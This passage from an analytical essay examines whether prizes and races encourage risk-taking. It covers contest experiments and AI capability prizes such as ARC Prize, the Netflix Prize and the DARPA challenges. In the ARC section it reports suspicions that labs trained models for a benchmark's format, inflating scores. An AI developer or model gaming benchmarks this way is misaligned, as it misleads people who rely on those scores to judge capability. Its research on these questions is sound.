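All four contests are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember a triumph or a string of deaths more readily than a prize that nobody came close to winning. In 1910 the publisher William Randolph Hearst offered $50,000 for a flight across the United States in under 30 days. Calbraith Rodgers made the crossing the next year, but it took him 49 days, and the offer expired unclaimed. In 2004 the hotel entrepreneur Robert Bigelow offered $50 million for a private spacecraft that could carry five people into orbit. That offer expired in 2010 without any test flights.

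A fair estimate of the danger would also require counting deaths on similar flights made without a prize. Some fliers did die on such flights, including Bertaud, whose court order had kept Chamberlin's plane on the ground. He was lost in the Atlantic in September 1927 while trying to fly to Rome, more than three months after Lindbergh had won Orteig's prize.

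## Do people take more risks when they compete for a reward?

The pilots who died in the aviation contests of 1927 had chosen a dangerous life, so other people might have taken fewer risks. Experiments can test ordinary volunteers. The sums of money are small and nobody gets hurt, but researchers can change one rule of a contest and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with a historical race.

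### An AI race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play a simplified AI race, based on the model in *To regulate or not*. Each player ran a company and competed against one other player. Each round, a Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the points if they tied.

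Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, while the rival got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they got 2 points each, and if both chose Safe, they got 1 each.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30% chance of losing everything.

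Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

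The group with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people and adjusts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks. In that analysis, the difference between the groups isn't statistically clear.

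It seems strange that people would ignore the difference between a 60% risk and a 90% risk. The rules of the game make it less strange. They give these average earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
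| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. The risk of a setback is then 7% in the group with a 60% maximum and 10% in the group with a 90% maximum, so playing Unsafe once pays almost equally well in both. Always playing Unsafe is worthwhile only if the rival is careless too, because always playing Safe is then even worse.

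### Copying a careless rival

Neither prediction held up, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. After a player chose Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had also chosen Safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

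Based on the table, self-interest alone could explain this. A player whose rival keeps choosing Unsafe will lose by staying Safe, and earns more by matching the rival at all three levels of risk. Some players may have feared falling behind or wanted to retaliate, but neither motive is needed to explain the results.

The copying effect is also less certain than the factor of 1.8 implies. The researchers registered in advance a type of analysis that allows some pairs to be more careless than others throughout. In that analysis, the factor falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also warn against reading the figure as the effect of a single move, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

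The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, although the paper's title refers to it. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Players who were behind also had a reason to be careless that real companies may lack. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe choices without risk.

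This experiment can't show whether a larger prize makes people less careful, because the prize was 100 points in every race. It also can't show how people would behave without a rival, because everyone had one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm others.

### What a contest adds

Measuring the effect of competition itself requires a comparison group that faces the same risks without a rival. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) included such a group in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*. In each of nine rounds, they gave 280 Norwegian students 100 experimental kroner apiece and let them bet any part of it on a lottery. A student had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and otherwise lost it.

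Of these students, 160 kept what they earned. The other 120 competed in groups of three. In each group, the student with the most money after nine rounds won 600 real kroner, a little over $100, and the other two got only a small fee for turning up. Average pay was about the same under both systems.

Competition increased risk-taking only when students placed a new stake and saw the results every round. In that case, competitors staked 60 of their 100 kroner on average, compared with 49 for students who kept their own earnings. When students chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw the results only afterwards, competitors staked slightly less than the others, 55 kroner compared with 59.

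Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that news matters because people dislike trailing and so avoid gambles that could put them far behind before they can react. Three rounds of bad luck would put them that far behind, but one round wouldn't. This is a guess, made after the results contradicted the prediction from game theory. Their statistical tests also treat a student's nine stakes as nine separate pieces of evidence, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. In the published version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) claim only a "tendency" for competitors to take more risk when they get more frequent news.

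The payoffs alone explain part of the effect of a winner-take-all contest. Students who kept their earnings lost money whenever a gamble failed. In the contest, coming last paid the same as coming second, so a student who expected to lose could gamble without risking any money. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it catches up is in a similar position.

People can also gamble when it reduces their chance of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a contest in which the best strategy was never to bet. In each of 15 rounds, 192 students started with 100 units each and could bet on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, with ties broken at random.

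If all four students in a group bet nothing, each has a 25% chance of the prize. A student who bets instead cuts their chance to 20%. If the other three bet, all three lose 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a student who has bet nothing then wins.

Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 18 units in groups of two and 37 in groups of four. But the prize was also larger in groups of four, at 100 kroner instead of 50, which kept average earnings the same. Either the additional rivals or the larger prize may have encouraged the larger bets.

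A cleaner comparison kept the group size at four and the prize at 100 kroner. When the students also learned how many units the last winner had finished with, the average bet rose from 37 to 50. The higher the last winner's total, the more the others bet in the next round. About a quarter of the students who were told this total never bet zero, and the average bet among that quarter rose from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

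The students seem to have learned the wrong lesson from an unrepresentative sample. They saw the high totals of winners who had gambled and been lucky, but not the results of those who had gambled and lost. AI companies could make the same mistake, because they see a competitor's successful launch but may never hear about the safety tests it skipped or how close it came to an accident.

Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win. This is a point against winner-take-all prizes, since a sponsor might reduce risk-taking by splitting the same money among several winners. However, the experiment concerned risks to the contestants' own results rather than to anyone's safety.

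### What people do when they fall behind

In the nine-round contest with frequent news, students who were behind staked 68 kroner on average, and those in the lead staked 47. Theory predicts this difference, because a student who is behind can win only if the standings change. The researchers didn't assign students to lead or trail, so the leaders may have differed from the others in other ways.

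The same pattern may hold where risk is physical. *The Influence of Ability, Rank, and Gender on Risk-Taking in Contests* (Feess, Jost and Müller, 2016) studied the Ski World Cup and measured risk by a skier's chance of dropping out. Risk in the second race rose with a skier's rank after the first, which seems to mean that skiers who were further behind took more chances.

A contestant who is ahead sometimes does best by taking a risk. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) let two contestants each choose a safe or a risky strategy. Their model predicts that the choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. Most people in their experiment behaved roughly as predicted.

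A made-up example shows why it matters whether risks are shared. One company is 5 points ahead of another. Either can try an untested method that adds or subtracts a random number of points, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the company that is behind tries it:

- If the leader plays safe, it stays ahead 69% of the time.
- If the leader also gambles and the two results are unrelated, it stays ahead only 64% of the time, because two sources of luck can now overturn its lead.
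- If the leader also gambles and the results have a correlation of 0.9, it stays ahead 87% of the time, because the method usually helps or hurts both companies.

The leader wants the gap between the companies to vary as little as possible, so in this example it should copy the gamble whenever the correlation between their results is above one half. The variance of the gap is *σ*² if only one company gambles and 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) if both do, where *σ* is the standard deviation of each result and *ρ* is the correlation.

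If frontier laboratories use similar methods, the leader may have good reason to match a competitor's shortcut. If the shortcut is dangerous, both laboratories would then be likely to fail in the same way. The laboratory that is behind would prefer a gamble that the leader can't copy.

Falling behind seems to affect effort differently from how it affects risk-taking. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory of patent races in which the leader should invest more than its rival. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the tie may not have been the reason.

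*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports another experiment, in which the researchers set the players' starting positions. Players who were level put in the most effort, followed by leaders, then those who were behind. In the lottery contests, however, the people who were behind took the most risk. The two results are compatible, since hard work is probably wasted when a rival is well ahead, while a gamble may take little effort and still win.

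If companies behave like these players, a laboratory that falls too far behind to win may slow down or cut corners, and measuring only its effort would not reveal the corner-cutting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader also takes risks when it knows that the runner-up is close behind.

### Does a larger reward make people less careful?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reward's size. Rivals, news, position and the number of winners can all change behaviour even when the prize stays the same, so evidence about them is only indirectly relevant to whether bigger prizes are dangerous.

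Earlier experiments on contests mostly measured effort. In *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) had people choose a number to represent their effort, with higher numbers costing more. Average choices were fairly close to the theoretical prediction, though individuals varied widely.

In that theory, a contestant works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra chance of winning multiplied by the *difference* between the prizes. If the cost rises with the square of effort, doubling the difference doubles the effort. Adding $1,000 to both prizes doesn't change effort, since a contestant gets the extra money either way. A sponsor could therefore spend much more without increasing effort, or increase effort without spending more by moving money from the second prize to the first. The experiment supports the link between rewards and effort, but its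 participants had no precautions to skip.

Racing drivers take more risks when they have more to gain from finishing near the top. *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (1992), by Brian Becker and Mark Huselid, compared professional motor races by their prize spread, meaning how much more the top finishers earned than those lower down. Drivers went faster and had more accidents in races with wider spreads. The effect on performance levelled off once the spread was already large. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is a point at which a bigger prize can no longer make teams race harder.

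This is the most direct evidence here that financial incentives can increase speed at the expense of safety. The drivers were professionals, the prizes were substantial, and a mistake could kill them. But prize spreads weren't assigned at random. A race with a wide spread may also be more prestigious, attract stronger drivers or take place on a faster track, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers know about and can measure. Faster cars will also have more accidents even if their drivers are just as attentive, so researchers can't tell from accidents alone how careful the drivers were.

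Drivers also can't save time by skipping the safety inspection or removing the roll cage, because the organisers won't let them start. An AI company that chooses its own tests can save time by cutting some of them. But the people deciding whether to launch a model have weeks to do so and colleagues who can object, while a driver has a fraction of a second to decide whether to overtake.

Competition between scientists is an example closer to AI research. Biologists compete to be first to work out a protein's three-dimensional structure, because the first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these structures that includes objective measures of their quality. They estimated how important each structure was likely to be from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand.

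The more important protein structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but with lower quality. Hill and Stein argue that each team has to choose between improving its work and publishing first. An important protein offers more credit to the winner, so more teams compete and each is more likely to be beaten if it waits.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would also lower the quality of their structures. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structures from large research consortia whose job was to solve many proteins, and whose scientists cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, the consortia's structures of important proteins should have been worse by a similar amount. But the links between importance, haste and low quality were much weaker in the consortia's work.

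The comparison isn't perfect, since the consortia may have chosen different proteins or used different equipment. It is still better than most evidence on races because it shows what similar scientists produced when they had less to gain from coming first. It also measures the quality of real research directly, whereas the lottery experiments had to use a bet as a stand-in for carelessness.

Hill and Stein's results can't separate the effect of a larger reward from the effect of more rivals. More teams work on important proteins, partly because the reward is larger. A large AI prize would probably also attract more competitors, which could increase the pressure on everyone even if the existing laboratories didn't care about the money.

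Scientists also don't bear all the harm that rushing causes. Other researchers may rely on a poor structure for years, perhaps to design a drug, before somebody corrects it. This is a mild version of Gan's hazard externality.

The only evidence here on how changing the amount of money affects safety comes from a single study of motor racing. The evidence that competing for a reward encourages carelessness is stronger, because it includes both the lottery contests and the protein data. Competition is also what a sponsor can influence most cheaply, since it costs nothing to choose how many entrants can win and what they learn about one another during the contest.

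## What have prizes for AI capabilities achieved?

Since 2004, sponsors have offered prizes for AI systems that can cross a desert, predict film ratings, solve puzzles and repair software. The sponsors published most of the scores. These can show whether a contest brought in new people and methods, but they seldom show whether the same capability would have arrived as soon without the money.

### The Netflix Prize, 2006 to 2009

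In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It gave entrants about 100 million past ratings. It also offered $50,000 a year for the best progress, if the winners described their methods publicly.

The best team improved on Netflix's program by 8.4% in the first year and 9.4% by the end of the second. Different methods made different mistakes, so an average of several predictions was usually more accurate than any one of them. Rivals therefore began to merge. A group from AT&T joined an Austrian team and then a Canadian one, and together they passed 10% in June 2009.

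Under the rules, this opened a 30-day period in which anyone could submit something better, so the prize would now go to the best entry by the deadline rather than the first to reach the target. Many of the remaining competitors merged into a team called The Ensemble. It tied with the AT&T group's team in the final test, with an improvement of 10.06%, and the AT&T group's team won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

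Netflix never used the complete winning system. Its engineers said in 2012 that they had adopted two methods from the first year's winning entry, but that the later methods didn't improve accuracy enough to justify the work of installing them. Netflix had also moved from DVDs to streaming, where it could learn from what people watched and relied less on ratings.

The most useful results came in the first year, and Netflix paid $50,000 for them, although many entrants were presumably drawn by the $1 million prize. One of the two methods, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The mathematical idea was old, but it spread quickly among entrants after Simon Funk explained his version on his blog in December 2006, giving away an advantage while he was still competing.

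The contest also threatened the privacy of customers who weren't competing. Netflix had removed customers' names from the data, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings could often find the customer's whole record. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission. None of the models of racing allows for a sponsor taking too few precautions, as Netflix did.

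### The DARPA driving contests, 2004 to 2007

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second contest in October 2005. This time five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 starters got further than the best vehicle of 2004. The larger prize may have helped, but teams also had another 18 months and had seen what went wrong the first time.

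In DARPA's third contest, in November 2007, driverless vehicles shared the streets of a disused air base with each other and with cars driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won $2 million. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws. The judges considered compliance when they chose the winner and removed vehicles that drove dangerously, so a team couldn't win on speed alone.

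DARPA had also given 11 teams up to $1 million each before the 2007 contest, so prize money alone can't explain the results. The idea of a self-driving vehicle predated DARPA's contests, too. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for nearly all of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals.

The contests probably did more by bringing people together. In 2009 Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He recruited several others from the contests, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. Other former entrants helped found the driverless car companies Cruise, Aurora and Argo AI. David Hall, who owned a loudspeaker company, built a spinning laser sensor for his 2005 entry and then sold it to other teams, and five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 used one.

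Nobody died in the contests, but a pedestrian died during the commercial race that followed. Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the early contests, left Google in 2016 and soon joined Uber. In messages disclosed in a lawsuit between the two companies, he told Uber's chief executive that he saw their work as a race they had to win. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona.

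The safety driver had been looking at her phone, but US investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

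Waymo, which moved more slowly than it had once promised, reported in 2025 that its cars had travelled 56.7 million miles without a driver and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Although this is the company's own analysis, it suggests that a careless competitor in a race won't necessarily be the one that succeeds.

DARPA's prizes can't explain Uber's decisions a decade later, when driverless-car companies were competing for a huge market. But if the contests sped up the industry's development, both the accidents and any life-saving benefits of driverless cars came sooner.

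### Three years of the ARC Prize

Knoop and Chollet have run the ARC Prize on Kaggle every year since 2024. Entrants send in a program, and Kaggle runs it on hidden puzzles without an internet connection. In the first contest, each program could use one P100 graphics processor for up to 12 hours (ARC Prize, 2024). The organisers set these limits to prevent cheating and reward efficiency, since a program with unlimited computing power might solve the puzzles by trying everything.

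Winners have to publish their code, so the organisers keep the grand prize open even if someone beats the benchmark in private. The prize goes to the first open solution, which may come long after the benchmark is first beaten.

About 1,430 teams entered the ARC Prize in 2024. The ARChitects won $25,000 for the best eligible score, 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but chose not to publish its method, so it couldn't win. Giving up the $25,000 would have been a small loss if the team thought its method might be worth more.

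The 2025 contest used a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about as many as the year before. The number of research papers submitted for a separate award rose from 47 to 90. ARC Prize (2025) lists $50,000 in awards for the best scores and $87,500 for the best papers. Nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025.

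In 2025, NVARC, a team of two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, got the top score, 24%, and won the first prize of $25,000. That sum was almost certainly too small to matter to NVIDIA. MindsAI came third with 12.6%, and this time published its code.

For 2026 the organisers doubled the total to $2 million, and ARC Prize now lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals. The results are due on 4 December 2026. The money combines several kinds of reward:

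- ARC-AGI-3, a new benchmark of small video games, has $850,000. A pre-launch version of the rules, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, sets aside $700,000 of this for the first eligible program to score 100%. The rest goes to the top scores at the end of the contest and at two earlier dates.
- ARC-AGI-2 has $700,000. The pre-launch rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offer $425,000 for the best score, subject to conditions on openness and the type of solution, and $200,000 for the first score of at least 85%.
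- The remaining $450,000 is presumably for papers.

For ARC-AGI-2, this moves most of the money from a prize for the first entrant to reach a target score to a prize for the best score by a deadline. The 2026 winner can collect a large sum without reaching 85%, a score nobody had reached before.

### New people, and some new methods

The easiest effect to see is the attention that prizes attract. The $1 million ARC-AGI contest had 700 entrants on Kaggle within about a day of its launch in 2024. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recalls in her essay *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that most people in AI had barely known about the benchmark before the prize was offered, even though there had been an earlier Kaggle contest on it in 2020.

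The new methods are harder to credit to the prize money. MindsAI had held the record of 34% since 2023, before Knoop and Chollet announced their prize. Mitchell writes that the team trained a language model on many variations of the puzzles, then trained it a little more on each new puzzle before answering. The 2024 and 2025 winners both used this general idea, called test-time training. The prize didn't produce it, but may have helped to refine and spread it.

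A better candidate for a new method is the Tiny Recursive Model, whose creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the top paper award in 2025. It starts with a guess and improves it in up to 16 steps. It has only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while large language models have many billions. It scored 45% on the original benchmark and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another award went to CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and learns each puzzle from scratch. It solved 20% of the original puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a home graphics card. But the Tiny Recursive Model built on earlier work, and we can't tell whether either model would have appeared without an award.

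The requirement to publish helped later entrants. NVARC combined an improved version of the ARChitects' system with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger report combining NVARC's published solution with their own program, which uses explicit rules and no neural network, and scoring 31.5% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Researchers have also adopted the contest's limits for their own work. *ARCANA* (2026) describes experiments that all ran offline on four processors for at most 12 hours, to match the 2026 rules.

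The first winners on ARC-AGI-3 relied heavily on language models developed by other companies. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the top three entries on 30 June all ran free models. The winner, the research company Tufa Labs, used one from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the other two used Google's Gemma. Tufa Labs said that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-built tools hurt performance. The third-placed entrant built an elaborate system for comparing possible moves but scored best with the extra parts turned off.

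This makes it harder to estimate how much progress a prize caused. If Alibaba or Google releases a better free model in spring, Kaggle scores will rise in summer regardless of the size of the prize.

The same people also tend to return. Tufa Labs had won a month-long preview of the ARC-AGI-3 contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* names MindsAI's leader, Jack Cole, as an adviser to the winning team. A prize can keep a small group working on one problem for years, and counting new entrants would not measure this effect.

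### Entrants against frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories have scored far higher than the people competing for the money:

| Benchmark | Best prize entry | Systems outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, late 2024 | 55.5%, or 53.5% among eligible entries | 87.5% (a preview of OpenAI's o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | 24% | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5), 54% (a system built on Gemini 3 Pro) |
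| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 31.5% (Case and Danger's own figure) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |

The hidden puzzles weren't always the same, and the budgets were very different. Per puzzle, NVARC spent about $0.20 in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, and the 54% system, from the company Poetiq, cost about $30. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as having $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. This limit made the entrants' problem harder in one respect, and their scores understate what their methods could do with more computing power.

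OpenAI's o3 passed the 85% target in December 2024, six months after the prize began, but it used far more computing power than the contest allowed. Neither o3 nor any other commercial system in the table qualified for the grand prize.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize raised that figure to 0.50% when it revised its paper in April. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

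These percentages reflect how efficiently the AI plays, not the share of games it wins. For each level of a game, the organisers divide the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the human gets no more than 100%. An AI could complete many levels and still score close to zero, so part of the rise since March could come from AIs completing levels in fewer actions.

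Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both figures date from the same day, so the difference shows how much the harness affects the score, not how fast the model improved.

### Could those systems have won the money?

The prize rules exclude GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 as their owners offer them, because customers reach both models over the internet and prize entries have no internet connection. The companies would also have to let entrants share any part of the system they didn't write, and publish their own code for anyone to use, which would give away their most valuable product.

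Even a company willing to do that would have to fit its model into the contest's hardware. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 entries are limited to one graphics processor for nine hours. Testing Astra with the standard harness cost about $26,000, slightly more than the first prize at either of the year's two earlier prize dates. The $700,000 grand prize requires a score of 100%.

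A frontier laboratory could enter a smaller open model, as the two NVIDIA researchers did in 2025. But the rise from under 1% to 62.7% came from systems that weren't eligible for prize money. A duty to publish may help limit racing, but it also kept the leading companies out of this contest.

By late 2026, the ARC-AGI-2 prize money was paying for a cheap, public version of a capability that companies already had. This could still speed up AI by giving the capability to more people, but that is different from bringing forward the date when anyone first has it. The risks also differ, because both careful and careless laboratories can use open methods.

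### A target without a payment

The laboratories evidently cared about the benchmark anyway. All four companies that ARC Prize counts as major laboratories (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reported ARC scores in documents about their models in 2025. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

In July 2026 OpenAI publicly objected to its GPT-5.6 Sol model's low score of 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the model did much better when it could remember what it had done. OpenAI claimed a score of 38.3% with its own settings, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general settings available to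 every customer were acceptable, as long as testers reported them and the cost. OpenAI stood to improve its reputation through this argument, though not to win a prize.

It is less clear whether companies trained their models specifically for the test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours without being told about the colours. ARC puzzles must therefore be well represented in its training data, but they are common online, and the organisers couldn't tell whether Google had included them on purpose.

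There is a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The model's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games. It did well on a puzzle with common rules, but worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The researcher behind Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on games of that kind, though they don't prove it. ARC Prize, however, credits the model with better reasoning.

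If companies did train for the format, the prize may have redirected their work without bringing AGI any closer. Mitchell had warned of this in 2024, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If the gains were general, companies might have learned of a real weakness from the benchmark, and the prize would deserve some credit for making the benchmark famous. A small prize could then influence companies that never compete for it. But those companies may have been working on the same weakness anyway, since customers also want AI systems that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

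### Prizes for mathematics, coding and cyber security

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half is for the first publicly shared AI model to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Smaller prizes reward progress on easier problems. In the round that ended in 2024, a team from the research group Numina and the AI company Hugging Face solved 29 of 50 problems. The second round, which ended in 2025, had harder problems, and a team from NVIDIA won by solving 34 of 50.

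As with ARC, companies reached the main target outside the contest. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, but neither company released its system's weights (parameters). That November the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that it said had matched this result. DeepSeek was also working outside the contest, so the prize wasn't needed to get such a model released openly.

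In another contest, the K Prize, programs have to fix real faults in software. The organisers collect the faults only after entries close, so nobody can train on the answers. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, promised $1 million to the first open model to score more than 90%. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round, and $50,000, in July 2025 by fixing 7.5% of the faults. The best systems at the time were scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the same skill.

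Some of that gap may exist because models had seen the public test's answers in training. But K Prize entrants also had limited computing power and couldn't use the best commercial models, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains. The first round mainly produced a cleaner measurement, which is useful both for judging the danger of AI and for building it.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had far more money and let teams use companies' best models. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided access to their models. DARPA awarded $29.5 million in total. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and seven finalists received $2 million each in 2024. The top three teams in the August 2025 final shared $8.5 million, including $4 million for the winner, Team Atlanta.

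In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The ability to find flaws is useful to attackers too, and DARPA gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one. It also asked the finalists to publish their systems, which helps defenders but makes the methods available to everyone else as well.

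This contest is an unusually clear case of a prize influencing a company that wasn't competing. In the 2024 semi-final, Team Atlanta's system found a real fault in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google researchers later wrote that this had inspired them to test their own AI system on SQLite, where it found a more serious flaw. The prize gave Google the idea for this test, but Google already had the system and didn't need prize money to use it.

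Governments have continued to use prizes for AI. The US health research agency and the United Arab Emirates both had new prizes in autumn 2026.

### Why additionality is hard to show

After the 2020 ARC contest, combining the two best programs gave a score of 31%. By 2023 the record was 34%, a rise of about a point a year. It then reached 55.5% within six months of the $1 million offer. On this comparison, the money seems to have made a large difference.

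But the organisers had also given entrants a faster processor and raised the time limit from five hours to 12, and free language models had improved. Mitchell thought MindsAI's early gains in 2024, from 34% to 43%, came largely from using more computing power. The 21 points cannot be divided among these causes without a similar contest that had the same hardware and free models but no prize.

Entrants' own accounts don't settle it either. NVIDIA's researchers already had salaries, and many winners of the paper prizes would have published something that year anyway. A week after the launch in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of programs for each puzzle and scored about 50% on a public set. His method couldn't win because it needed internet access and too much time, so the chance of collecting the money can't have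 prompted his work, although the announcement may well have. He might have done the same for an equally famous contest without prize money, but such a contest probably wouldn't have become as famous.

A sponsor with several similar benchmarks could learn more about the effect of prize money by awarding it to some of them at random and giving all of them the same publicity and hardware. Differences in the number of entrants and in their scores would then be much better evidence. This would still miss some of the effect, since a prize for one benchmark could draw people away from the others, and laboratories might apply lessons from the published solutions to all the benchmarks.

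## How are AI companies and their staff rewarded for reaching a capability?

The companies with the highest ARC scores couldn't win the prize money with those systems, but they could earn far more from contracts, shares and customers. Hardly any of these rewards work like a prize, which pays a stated sum for a stated capability. The closest was the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, which ended in April 2026.

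### The AGI clause

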